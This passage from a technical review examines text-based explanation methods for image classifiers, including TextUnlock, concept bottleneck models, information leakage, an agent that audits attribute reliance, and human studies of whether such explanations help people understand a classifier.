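The last of these tests repeats the whole procedure on a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing about tigers, so if the text interface still produces convincing explanations, they must come from somewhere else. The interface passes if its results on the untrained network are no better than chance, or at least far worse than on the trained one.

Even random layers preserve some information about colour and texture, and the linear map that Text-to-Concept fits to CLIP could use it to produce sensible words for simple photographs (own inference). Those words would describe information that is present in the network's features but that the network has no meaningful way of using.

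A variant keeps the trained image network and randomises only W. Text-to-Concept's scores would not change, because they don't depend on W, so they cannot by themselves explain a decision. TextUnlock's mapper would need retraining on the new class probabilities, and its answers should change. The shuffled control in TextUnlock's scene test is related, but Sammani and colleagues used it to measure accuracy on scenes, not to check explanations.

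### A benchmark of classifiers with known reliances

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduces 130 object recognition models whose reliance on certain attributes is known. The 18 types of reliance include colour, material, setting, and the age or gender of a person in the picture. For example, one model recognises vases but gives them a higher score if they contain flowers. Some of the reliances are deliberately unusual, such as an apron detector's higher scores for aprons worn by men.

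Each model combines two existing programs. An object detector looks for the vase and gives it a score. A second program, usually the image-text model SigLIP, checks for the flowers, and if they are missing, the model reduces the score. The size of the reduction is unclear because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other about the setting that controls it. Li and colleagues treat a setting of 0.9 as strong reliance on the flowers and 0.5 as weak reliance.

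They used the benchmark to test an automated agent based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent proposes an explanation, generates or edits pictures to test it, and records the model's scores. It then checks its conclusion on ten new pictures that should score high and ten that should score low. If the results don't fit, it starts another round. The limit was ten rounds, but most runs stopped after two to four.

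The agent's explanations predicted the models' scores better with each round and came close to matching the true descriptions. GPT-4 compared the agent's explanations of strong reliances with those of three simpler methods and judged the agent's closer to the truth in 59% to 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no difference. The agent did worse on the unusual reliances, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the language model's expectations about what is normal.

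Reliance on two attributes was harder to detect. The agent found both in four of the five models that required both attributes, such as a bench that is wooden and on a beach. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only one of five models. An earlier agent without the self-checking step never found both. With five models in each group, these results are very rough, but they suggest that a correct explanation can miss half of what a model relies on.

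The benchmark in its current form can't test TextUnlock or Text-to-Concept. The reliance acts on the final score, outside any network, so there are no features a mapper could recover it from. An engineer could train an ordinary network to reproduce a benchmark model's scores, confirm that the network has learned the reliance, and attach the text interface to that network (own proposal).

The agent's testing method is also useful without the benchmark. If a text interface gives "wetland habitat" as the reason for a prediction, the engineer can generate pictures of the same bird with and without wetlands and compare the original logits. This test doesn't require the mapper or a concept vector, but it depends on the image generator, so the engineer should also check the result on real photographs. Li and colleagues found that effect sizes differed considerably between generated and real pictures.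 For the object detector YOLOv8, a biker's pose changed the average score by 0.03 in generated pictures and 0.15 in real ones. For CLIP, a classroom setting changed the score for "teacher" by 0.05 in generated pictures and 0.02 in real ones.

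## Building concept explanations and captions from text scores

To explain a prediction in words, a program has to combine many text scores. Sammani and colleagues do this either by building a second classifier that predicts the class from scores for named concepts, or by using the mapped features to guide a language model in writing a caption.

### Predicting a class from named concepts

The second classifier is a concept bottleneck model, which makes predictions in two stages. In an example from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), the first stage scores concepts such as "bone spurs", and the second stage uses those scores to predict how severe a patient's arthritis is. The image can affect the prediction only through the concept scores, so a doctor could see which finding raised the prediction and correct any finding that was wrong.

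The first models of this kind needed people to label the concepts in every training image. Later ones took the concept scores from CLIP but still trained a linear layer to turn them into classes. Sammani and colleagues avoid both with a classifier already converted by TextUnlock, which maps its features into text space:

1. Encode the 20,000 most common English words with the text encoder and stack the vectors as the rows of a matrix C.
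2. For a photograph, compute the similarity between the mapped features f̃ and each word. These are the concept scores.
3. Compute the similarity between each word and each class name. These are the weights.
4. For each class, multiply every concept score by its weight and add up the products. The class with the highest total is the prediction.

None of these steps involves training, so a user can change the word list at any time. With c_z for the vector of word z and u_i for the vector of class i, the total for class i is

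$$S_i = \sum_{z} (\tilde{f} \cdot c_z)(c_z \cdot u_i)$$

The matrix form for all classes at once is

$$S = (\tilde{f}\, C^{\top})(C\, U^{\top}) = \tilde{f}\,(C^{\top} C)\,U^{\top}$$

The words now appear only in CᵀC, a 384 by 384 table called the Gram matrix. Sammani and colleagues point out that if this were the identity matrix, S would equal f̃Uᵀ, the logits of the text-based head without any concepts.

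The earlier example with three classes and two dimensions illustrates this. The photograph's mapped features are (0.96, 0.28), and its similarities are 0.96 with tiger and 0.80 with zebra. Let the only two concepts be "striped" at (0.8, 0.6) and "fins" at (0.6, −0.8).

| Concept | Score | Weight for tiger | Contribution to tiger | Weight for zebra | Contribution to zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
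| Striped | 0.936 | 0.80 | 0.749 | 0.96 | 0.899 |
| Fins | 0.352 | 0.60 | 0.211 | −0.28 | −0.099 |
| Total | | | 0.960 | | 0.800 |

The totals equal the original similarities because the two concept vectors are at right angles, which makes CᵀC the identity (own example).

### Removing words that repeat the class name

Without a filter, the best concept for a tiger shark would probably be "shark". Sammani and colleagues therefore remove the class name, each word in it, its parent categories such as "fish" and "animal", its synonyms, and other species in the same category. The language model GPT-4o-mini lists the related words for each class, such as "carp" and "vertebrate" for the tench.

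None of the remaining words appear in the training prompts, so Sammani and colleagues conclude that the mapper generalises to meanings related to the class names. But the filter removes only the most obvious repetitions of the class name. A word such as "jaws" can still score high for a shark just because the text encoder places it near "shark". The filter also seems to miss some synonyms, such as "duck" for the drake.

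### The dumbbell and the arm

Sammani and colleagues ranked concepts by contribution, which is the concept score times the weight for the predicted class. For one photograph that the classifier recognised as a dumbbell, the top concept was "lift arm on the side". They present this result as a description in words of a known bias that the original classifier has learned. Most training photographs of dumbbells show an arm lifting one, so the classifier may have learned to treat the arm as part of the object.

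The bias may well be real, but this example is weak evidence for it. The phrase came from the concept set of an earlier method, LF-CBM, rather than from the 20,000 common words. LF-CBM used a language model to write concepts for ImageNet's classes, and a language model prompted about dumbbells would probably produce phrases about arms and lifting.

The calculation then favours phrases that suit the class name. If the mapped features lie close to the class vector u, the contribution of concept c is approximately (own derivation)

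$$(\tilde{f} \cdot c)(c \cdot u) \approx (c \cdot u)^2$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the photograph. If "lift arm on the side" has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the dumbbell prompt, it contributes about 0.25 for every photograph mapped close to that prompt, including one of a dumbbell lying on the floor. The paper's scorpion example has the same weakness, since the top concepts described the scorpion as venomous, which a photograph cannot show.

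An engineer could compare the phrase's score on photographs of dumbbells with and without arms. If the score hardly changes, the explanation's mention of an arm probably comes from the text encoder. To test whether the classifier relies on arms, the engineer would have to erase the arm from a photograph and see whether the original dumbbell logit falls.

A single concept also accounts for very little of the prediction score. Sammani and colleagues acknowledge wrong associations, such as singers for the drake, but note that these contribute only about 0.01% of the score. If all 20,000 words contributed equally, each would account for 0.005% (own arithmetic). A word can therefore contribute twice the average and still be negligible, which may also be true of many sensible words in an explanation.

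### How much of the accuracy comes from the image network

Sammani and colleagues report that their concept models outperform all earlier CLIP-based ones, even though the earlier models train their last layer on labels. The table compares some of their models with the best CLIP baseline for each of two network types. Both baselines use DN-CBM, the method from *Discover-then-Name* (2024).

| Image network | Concept model | ImageNet accuracy |
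|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | DN-CBM | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | TextUnlock | 73.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DN-CBM | 79.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | TextUnlock | 79.3% |
| ViT-B/16, newer training recipe | TextUnlock | 83.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, with extra pretraining | TextUnlock | 86.4% |

The lead is one point for ResNet-50, and the CLIP baseline is slightly ahead for the standard ViT-B/16. The larger leads come from better image networks. The newer training recipe alone adds 3.9 points for ViT-B/16 with the same concept method. The network that reaches 86.4% was also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and it scores 87.50% with its original head.

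The ResNet-50 comparison is also uneven, because the ordinary ResNet-50 learned from labelled photographs of exactly the 1,000 classes in the test, while CLIP learned from general image-text pairs. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) tested the same concept methods on both kinds of network. With five concepts per class, replacing CLIP's ResNet-50 with the ordinary one raised LF-CBM's accuracy from 52.88% to 60.30%, and that of the paper's own method, VLG-CBM, from 59.74% to 73.15%. These gains of 7 to 13 points from the network alone are much larger than TextUnlock's one-point lead.

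VLG-CBM also comes within a point of TextUnlock's 73.9% on the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 while using only five concepts per class. Using so few concepts depends on training with labels. TextUnlock's concept stage doesn't need labels, which helps someone who has no labelled images.

It is fairer to judge the concept stage by comparing the concept model with the text-based head on the same network. The concept model scores 1.9 points lower for ResNet-50, 1.4 lower for ViT-B/16 and 0.9 lower for the best ConvNeXtV2 (own arithmetic).

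### Meaningless concepts should do about as well

High accuracy would support the concepts only if bad concepts gave low accuracy. In the example, replacing "striped" and "fins" with "Tuesday" at (1, 0) and "invoice" at (0, 1) gives the same totals for tiger and zebra, because any two perpendicular vectors of length 1 make CᵀC the identity.

Something similar happens with 20,000 random vectors of length 1 in 384 dimensions (own derivation). Multiplying a random vector by its own transpose gives a matrix whose average is the identity divided by 384, because the squares of the 384 entries add up to 1 and no direction is more likely than another. Adding up 20,000 such matrices gives

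$$C^{\top} C \approx \frac{20{,}000}{384}\, I \approx 52\, I \quad\Rightarrow\quad S \approx 52\, \tilde{f}\, U^{\top}$$

Multiplying every logit by 52 does not change which is highest, so the concept model would predict almost the same classes as the text-based head.

The match is not exact. After division by 52, the typical error in a class similarity s is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + s^2}{20{,}000}}$$

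or between 0.007 and 0.010. The predicted class should therefore change mainly for photographs whose two highest similarities are within about 0.02 of each other. Many of those are photographs on which the head was undecided anyway, so random vectors should give ResNet-50 an accuracy close to the head's 75.80%. They might even do better than the 73.9% of the real words, which are spread less evenly through text space and so distort the logits more.

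This is a calculation, and Sammani and colleagues do not report the corresponding experiment. The experiment would be easy to run on a converted classifier, since only C has to be replaced. A second version should use random strings of letters or words, because a text encoder does not spread its vectors evenly over all directions.

One of their results fits the calculation. ViT-B/16 reaches 79.30% accuracy with the general word list but 76.37% with concepts that a language model wrote for the classes. Three other networks lose 2.3 to 2.6 points. Sammani and colleagues blame false associations in the language model's concepts. The algebra suggests another reason: concepts written for animals and objects cover text space less evenly than a list that also includes "office" and "institute" (own inference). A list can apparently give higher accuracy even when most of its words are irrelevant to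 the photograph.

Sammani and colleagues also argue that adding CᵀC preserves the classifier's basic reasoning because it leaves U unchanged. If CᵀC is close to a multiple of the identity, the predicted classes stay the same, but the choice of words hardly affects them. The probabilities still change, because multiplying the logits by 52 makes softmax far more confident unless the program divides by 52 again. If CᵀC is far from any multiple of the identity, the words matter, but the concept model weights the mapped features differently from the text-based head.

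### Random words and leakage in trained concept models

The same problem occurs in other concept models. Yan, Wang and colleagues, in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, used CLIP to score photographs of 200 bird species against phrases and trained a linear layer on the scores. They compared bird descriptions from GPT-3 with random phrases such as "boy champagne" and "allied whose acrobat". With 512 phrases, the layer was as accurate using random phrases as it was using the descriptions. With 64, its accuracy using random phrases fell sharply.

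They suggest that the vectors for random phrases are nearly at right angles to each other, so with as many phrases as feature dimensions, the scores preserve all the information in the features. The linear layer can then classify the photograph as if there were no bottleneck. Phrases such as "red wings" and "orange wings" have similar vectors, so their scores preserve less information and they did worse than random phrases when many phrases were used. They did better than random phrases when only a few were used.

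Srivastava and colleagues proved a related result. Suppose the image features have d dimensions and a random, untrained layer turns them into k concept scores. The average squared error in copying any linear classifier with weights w from these scores is at most

$$E(k) \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\|w\|^2 \quad \text{for } k < d$$

and zero when k is at least d. Here λ_max measures how much the features vary in their most variable direction. TextUnlock's concept model has 384 mapped features and 20,000 concepts, about 52 times as many as are needed for a perfect copy.

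This is an extreme case of information leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they name. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form, task leakage, by the condition

$$I(\hat{C}; Y) > I(C; Y)$$

where I is mutual information, Ĉ is the predicted concept, C is its true value and Y is the class. In the two-dimensional example, the tiger photograph scores 0.936 for "striped", and a photograph mapped exactly to the zebra vector scores 0.96. The true answer is "yes" for both, but the difference of 0.024 tells them apart. A model with thousands of such scores can recover the class from small differences that have nothing to do with stripes.

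Measuring leakage requires true labels for the concepts, and even a low value needs checking. One model compared in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) had almost no leakage only because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

Srivastava and colleagues proposed limiting the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class. They compared a random layer with LF-CBM and with VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to find concepts in the training photographs. The ImageNet results below are for ResNet-50, and the bird results are for the smaller ResNet-18.

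| Concept layer | ImageNet, 5 concepts per class | ImageNet, average over 5 to 30 | 200 bird species, 5 concepts per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.49% | 61.97% | 68.91% |
| LF-CBM | 60.30% | 67.92% | 53.51% |
| VLG-CBM | 73.15% | 73.98% | 75.79% |

On ImageNet, the limit of five concepts separates real concepts from random ones. It works less well on the bird task, where the random layer beats LF-CBM by 15 points. A limit on the number of concepts therefore needs a random control on the same task (own inference).

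The top five concepts do not fully explain the predictions of a model that uses many more. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class, 49.21% of LF-CBM's bird predictions changed, compared with 0.12% for VLG-CBM, which they had trained with that limit. TextUnlock's concept model has a weight for almost every word and class, so a chart of its top few words leaves out nearly all of the calculation.

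VLG-CBM also leaks class information. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, traced the leak to the model's training labels. The detector looks for a concept only in photographs of the class that the concept was written for. If "umbrella" is assigned to cardinals, every positive example of "umbrella" shows a cardinal, and the concept layer learns to recognise cardinals instead of umbrellas. With random words as concepts, VLG-CBM came close to the original classifier's accuracy on birds while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

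De Santis and colleagues counted the concepts needed to cover 95% of the contributions to a prediction. When they let VLG-CBM's detector search all photographs for each concept, accuracy fell for both real and random words, and real words did slightly better when few concepts contributed. Their own method, which takes its concepts from the classifier's features using a sparse autoencoder, reached 72.18% accuracy on ImageNet with ResNet-50 and five contributing concepts. But they acknowledge that random words still do much better than chance, so limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage without eliminating it.

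Another approach is to split the decision into a hierarchy of smaller ones. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), such a model reached only 75% accuracy with random concepts on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, while an ordinary flat model did better with the same number of random concepts. Even 75% is far above the 10% expected from guessing.

A useful test for TextUnlock would keep five words per class and compare real words with random ones (own proposal). If the real words classify clearly better, their meanings contribute something to the classification. This test would not replace the separate tests of whether the original head W relies on those words.

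### Changing the concepts by hand

An intervention changes some concept scores and records how the predictions change, which can be useful when a model relies on few concepts. De Santis and colleagues describe a skin lesion that their model misclassified as a basal cell carcinoma because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests". Setting that score to zero gave the correct class. Leakage makes such corrections less dependable. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting a concept in a leaky model can lower accuracy because the true value lacks the extra information the model was using.

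Sammani and colleagues ran two intervention tests. The first follows a test in *Discover-then-Name* that uses Waterbirds, a dataset whose training photographs show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. A model trained on these photographs can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird, in which case it fails when the backgrounds are swapped.

Sammani and colleagues selected 140 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 70 of waterbirds and 70 of landbirds, and used "waterbird" and "landbird" as the only class names. In one intervention they set the bird concepts to zero. In the other they kept the bird concepts and multiplied all others by 0.1. The table shows results for three of the five networks.

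| Network | Before | Bird concepts removed | Other concepts reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeiT-B/16 | 54.29% | 41.43% | 58.57% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 53.57% | 42.14% | 59.29% |
| DINOv2 | 52.86% | 43.57% | 59.29% |

The changes go in the expected direction for all five networks. But the gains of 4 to 6 points amount to six to nine more correct photographs, and the margin of error for an accuracy near 54% on 140 photographs is about 8 points (own arithmetic). The starting accuracies could therefore come from guessing. Sammani and colleagues attribute them to reliance on backgrounds, but the two prompts may separate the birds poorly. In *Discover-then-Name*, the model had trained on Waterbirds and started from 82.8%, so it had a clearer ability to improve on.

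The second test is the earlier one with ten ImageNet classes. Setting the five concepts for an image's own class to zero lowered the ResNet-50 version's accuracy to 76.0%. All five networks lost about 20 points, a much clearer effect than in the first test.

However, some drop is almost guaranteed (own argument). The program uses the correct label to choose which concepts to remove, and those concepts usually add more to the correct class than to the other nine. Removing them therefore puts the correct class at a disadvantage even if their names don't describe the photograph. The list also contains words that the main experiment's filter would have removed, such as "fish" for the tench and "dog" for the English springer.

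Without "small", "white", "round", "rubber" and "dimples", the model still classifies about three quarters of the golf ball photographs correctly, using only 45 concepts written for other classes, such as "orchestral" and "gasoline". This suggests that the scores for unrelated concepts carry a lot of information about the class, as expected under leakage. A control should remove five meaningless vectors that are as similar to the class name as the real concepts are. If accuracy falls equally far, the test measures similarity to the name rather than the importance of dimples.

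### Writing captions from the mapped features

Mapped features can also guide a language model as it writes a sentence. Sammani and colleagues adapt ZeroCap, which originally used CLIP. Their search with a frozen GPT-2 is nearly the same as the one described earlier for feature-space explanations, but it makes comparisons in text space. The text encoder turns each possible sentence into a vector, and the program steers GPT-2 towards words that make this vector more similar to f̃. The program then keeps the most similar of 20 finished sentences, and neither step uses CLIP. A larger version of GPT-2 did not improve the results.

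The captions were tested on COCO, a collection of photos of everyday scenes with captions written by people. BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with the human ones. CIDEr also compares word sequences but gives more weight to distinctive ones, and SPICE compares the objects, properties and relations mentioned. Higher scores are better for all three.

| Method | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | SPICE |
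|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroCap, with CLIP | 2.6 | 14.6 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50, guiding GPT-2 | 1.43 | 15.9 | 6.2 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, guiding GPT-2 | 1.60 | 17.9 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50, words combined by GPT-4o-mini | 4.10 | 17.0 | 6.6 |

With ResNet-50, the method beats ZeroCap on CIDEr and SPICE but gets a much lower BLEU-4. Sammani and colleagues think the captions have the right content but the wrong style. To test this, they gave GPT-4o-mini the highest-scoring words and verbs for each photograph, along with six COCO captions as examples. BLEU-4 rose to 4.10 and CIDEr only to 17.0, which supports their explanation. This doesn't show that the method beats ZeroCap on BLEU-4, because ZeroCap had neither the examples nor the stronger language model. The word list also affects CIDEr, which fell to 12.0 for ResNet-50 when concepts written for ImageNet replaced the common words.

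The captions are often lists of objects. For a bathroom, one network produced "shower curtain, bathing room and toilet". For a photograph of a dog with vegetables, BeiT-L/16's caption mentioned both, ConvNeXtV2's only the vegetables and ViT-B/16's only the dog. Sammani and colleagues present this as a way to compare how classifiers "see" the image. The differences may be real, but shower curtains, broccoli and Labradors are all ImageNet classes, so each classifier's list of most likely classes might show the same differences. A sensible control would guide GPT-2 with ConSE's weighted average of the class-name vectors (own proposal).

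An excellent caption would not necessarily be a faithful explanation. COCO's measures score a sentence by how well it matches what people wrote about the photograph, and people describe the scene, not the evidence a classifier uses. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, "a husky standing outside" could score well while leaving out the snow. As in feature space, the search never checks whether the sentence's content affects the husky logit in W. GPT-2 can also add details because they often occur together in text.

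## Whether questions in words help people understand a classifier

A faithful explanation is of little use if people learn nothing from it. The case for text explanations rests on four claims. Words can name a property such as "scaly texture", while a heatmap only marks a place in the image. A user can ask about any cue, including one that nobody has labelled. A few words can summarise a classifier's behaviour on thousands of images. People can read text explanations without special training.

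Most of the experiments with people that are relevant to these claims tested heatmaps or sentences written by language models. None gave people text scores from a frozen classifier, so the results apply only indirectly to methods such as TextUnlock.

### What people learn from heatmaps

One way to test whether people understand a classifier is to have them predict its output for new images. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) did this with 64 participants (a number inferred from its statistics). They predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly with heatmaps and 55.1% without, a barely statistically significant difference.

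Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment with 1,150 people recruited online. Each participant saw five images with the classifier's predictions, and some groups also saw heatmaps. All participants then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images, shown without heatmaps because a heatmap could give away the answer. Everyone completed three such rounds. The table shows accuracy in the last round. Utility is accuracy with heatmaps relative to accuracy without them, over all three rounds.

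| Task | Without heatmaps | Best heatmap method | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a classifier that relied on the background | 62.9% | 84.1% | 1.34 |
| Leaves from two plant families | 78.6% | 86.3% | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox, with ResNet-50 | 58.8% | 58.2% | 1.00 |

Heatmaps helped people notice that a classifier was using snow or grass to identify the animal, but they did not help with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the heatmap marks a fox's ears, the user still doesn't know whether their width or their pointed shape matters. The researchers also found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation. But there were only three tasks, so some other difference between the fox task and the others could explain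 the result.

They also found that the heatmaps that did best on a standard faithfulness test were not the most useful to people. An explanation therefore has to pass separate tests of whether it is faithful and whether people can use it.

Words may not help where heatmaps fail. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar test with 465 participants to study concepts shown as image regions. Its method finds a few features that are enough to reproduce a prediction, then blurs parts of the image to find which one activates each feature. Participants learned more from these regions than from two older concept methods in the tasks with huskies and wolves and with otters and beavers. In the fox task, no method beat showing the predictions alone, but participants already predicted the classifier correctly 84% to 89% of the time without an explanation, which left little room for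 improvement.

Neither experiment tested phrases such as "narrow ears". A new experiment could repeat the fox task with three groups, one seeing only the predictions, one seeing predictions with heatmaps, and one seeing predictions with phrases (own proposal). It is plausible that naming a property helps people more than marking a place in the image, but this is untested for classifiers like these.

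### Text and heatmaps for chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared text explanations with heatmaps. The 85 participants, doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, each judged 80 X-rays. For every X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time. Twenty X-rays came with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with text and 20 with both. The same image network made all the suggestions, and a text generator trained on radiology reports wrote the text explanations from that network's features.

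Participants liked text best and heatmaps least. They thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Overall, their own accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, they were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heatmaps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Text made them more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

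Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. Correct details helped participants when the suggestion was right but hurt when it was wrong, because they made a wrong diagnosis look well supported. With text explanations rated above average, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion than when they saw no explanation.

Text and heatmaps together worked best when right suggestions came with good explanations and wrong ones with poor explanations. In those cases, the combination raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. A doctor can't know in advance which cases these are, so they can't count on the gain (own argument). *SketchXplain* (2026), which proposes sketches as explanations, points out that verbal concepts are not linked to a place in the image. A heatmap may help by letting the doctor check whether the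 text describes something that is really there.

These results support the claim that people find text easy to use, but that ease is also part of the problem. Participants also took longer with text, averaging 42.8 seconds per X-ray compared with 36.0 seconds without an explanation.

### Asking about a cue by name

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people can detect a classifier's reliance on an irrelevant cue. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers had learned to rely on a planted cue. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible cues. The table shows the median rating of the flawed classifiers.

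| What participants saw | Not told about the cues | Told about the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Participants rejected the flawed classifiers only when they had concept scores and had been warned about the cues. Under the same conditions, they gave the sound classifiers a median rating of 3, so the medians for flawed and sound classifiers differed by one point.

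The concept scores came from concept activation vectors. With TextCAVs, a user could get such scores for a newly suspected concept from a phrase alone. This supports the claim that text lets users test hypotheses for which nobody has labelled examples, provided they think of the right hypothesis.

Concept scores can falsely reassure users who don't ask about the feature a classifier wrongly relies on. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays and made one of them rely on a hospital's tag. When they compared the networks using only medical concepts, a statistical test could not distinguish the flawed network from the normal one, so a user who asked only about bones would have missed the flaw. For a network that relied on a blurred background, the concept scores failed even when the researchers asked about blur directly.

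A later paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues after all. It proposes a way to measure how well any type of explanation reveals them. But a measurable difference between two sets of explanations helps in practice only if the user notices it and understands what it means (own argument).

### Describing a classifier's errors in words

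A user who doesn't know what to ask can start from the classifier's mistakes. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, describe a method called Bias-to-Text:

1. Collect the images of a class that the classifier gets wrong.
2. Have a captioning model describe each one, and extract the most common keywords.
3. Use CLIP to check whether each keyword fits the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones.

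The score for a keyword a in step 3 is the difference between two average similarities:

$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

For a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 on the misclassified waterbirds, while "bird" scored −0.09. The word "bird" is common in the captions but fits both groups equally well, so it says nothing about the errors. (The scores are presumably cosine similarities multiplied by 100.) Some of the other findings were:

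| Images | Keywords for the errors | What the errors have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities with blond hair | "man" | The classifier often fails on blond men |
| Wardrobes in low-income countries | "cave" | The wardrobes are in dark rooms |
| Stoves in low-income countries | "fire" | The stoves use an open fire |
| ImageNet photographs with artificial frost | "window" | The frost looks like a window pane |

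The researchers confirmed the first of these findings and the one about waterbirds by retraining the classifiers. They used the keywords to sort the training images into groups with CLIP, then trained to improve accuracy on the worst group. That accuracy rose from 47.7% to 90.4% for hair colour and from 62.6% to 90.7% for birds. Retraining with the true group labels gave 90.0% and 89.9%, so the keywords identified the right groups.

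This is strong evidence that words can summarise errors over many images, but it doesn't establish which cue the classifier uses. For example, the hair classifier might fail on men because it relies on hair length, and "man" would still be the most common keyword (own argument). The captions describe the photographs, not the classifier's features, so the classifier affects the keywords only through the choice of images.

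In the same paper's best-known example, ants photographed with flowers are mistaken for bees. This error came from CLIP, used as a classifier without further training, so it is not evidence about a closed-set classifier. In another example, the keyword "bee" appeared for photographs labelled "fly", but some of those photographs did show bees and had the wrong label. A user should look at the images behind a keyword before blaming the classifier.

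*Learned Visual Features to Textual Explanations* (Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2023) introduces TExplain, a method that generates text from the classifier's features instead. TExplain trains a small network on 14 million captioned images to pass the frozen classifier's features to a language model. The language model writes 1,000 sentences for each image, and TExplain keeps the most frequent words.

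Taghanaki and colleagues first tested the method on a classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs, after adding red apples to all the cat photographs. "Apple" was among the frequent words for cats but not for dogs, although the dogs in the test photographs also had apples beside them. They see this as confirmation that the words reflect what the classifier learned. But a classifier that uses apples to recognise cats should also detect an apple next to a dog. The word could be missing for dogs because the text follows the predicted class and adds whatever usually accompanies it (own argument). A second classifier trained without apples would have been a useful control.

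Their experiment with backgrounds is more convincing because it includes a follow-up test. For photographs of fish, "water" was a more frequent word than "fish", and for birds the frequent words included "tree" and "branch". Prompted by these words, the researchers covered the bird in a photograph with part of its background. The classifier still predicted kinds of bird, which confirmed that the background was enough for the prediction.

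### A right label with a wrong reason

A model can classify an image correctly but give a wrong reason. In *Doubly Right Object Recognition*, Mao, Teotia and colleagues measured how often image-text models get both the class and the reason right. They asked GPT-3 for visual features that identify each class, such as a crest of feathers for a peacock, then used Google image search to find photographs of the class that showed each feature. The version of their dataset for ImageNet's 1,000 classes has 5,810 features and about 271,000 photographs.

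The model receives the sentence "This is a photo of [category] because there is [rationale]" for every combination of category and rationale, and ranks these sentences by similarity to the photograph. Its rationale counts as correct if the one used to find the photograph is among the highest-ranked. The table shows the results for a large version of CLIP.

| Image collection | Label and reason right | Label right, reason wrong | Label wrong, reason right | Both wrong |
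|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 everyday classes | 42.57% | 44.52% | 7.06% | 5.84% |
| 101 kinds of food | 5.73% | 70.07% | 4.30% | 19.91% |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.72% | 50.00% | 4.34% | 44.94% |

On the ImageNet classes, only about one in 70 correct labels came with a correct reason (own arithmetic), so label accuracy is a very poor measure of whether the explanations are right.

The model may have used the right evidence for some of the other 69. The task is very hard, because 1,000 classes and 5,810 features give 5.8 million possible sentences. The benchmark also defines the right reason by what GPT-3 suggested and the search engine found. If a model recognises a peacock by its crest but the photograph came from a search for its tail, the benchmark can count the true reason as wrong (own argument).

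Mao and colleagues also trained extra inputs for the model, called a "why prompt", to improve its reasons. On the ten everyday classes, the share of images for which the model got both the label and the reason right rose from 42.57% to 70.82%. But they trained these inputs on photographs paired with correct reasons, so the model learned what people would accept as a reason. The extra inputs also change how the model processes the image. Better scores on this benchmark therefore don't make its explanations more faithful to the original model.

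### Objections and replies

The X-ray study suggests that fluent text can persuade people without helping them, and other studies support this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles. They got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on the AI more. Much of the increase came when the AI was wrong, and people's accuracy hardly changed.

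Text does not always have this effect. Cohen and colleagues also gave 80 people logic questions from the American law school admission test. Those who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, while those who also saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right. One possible reason is that readers could check each step against the question (own inference). A user who reads that a classifier relied on "wetland habitat" can check whether the photograph shows a wetland, but not whether the classifier used it. The interface should therefore also show how much the original logit changes when the wetland is removed. A list of words with scores may persuade people less than a full sentence, but these studies did not test that.

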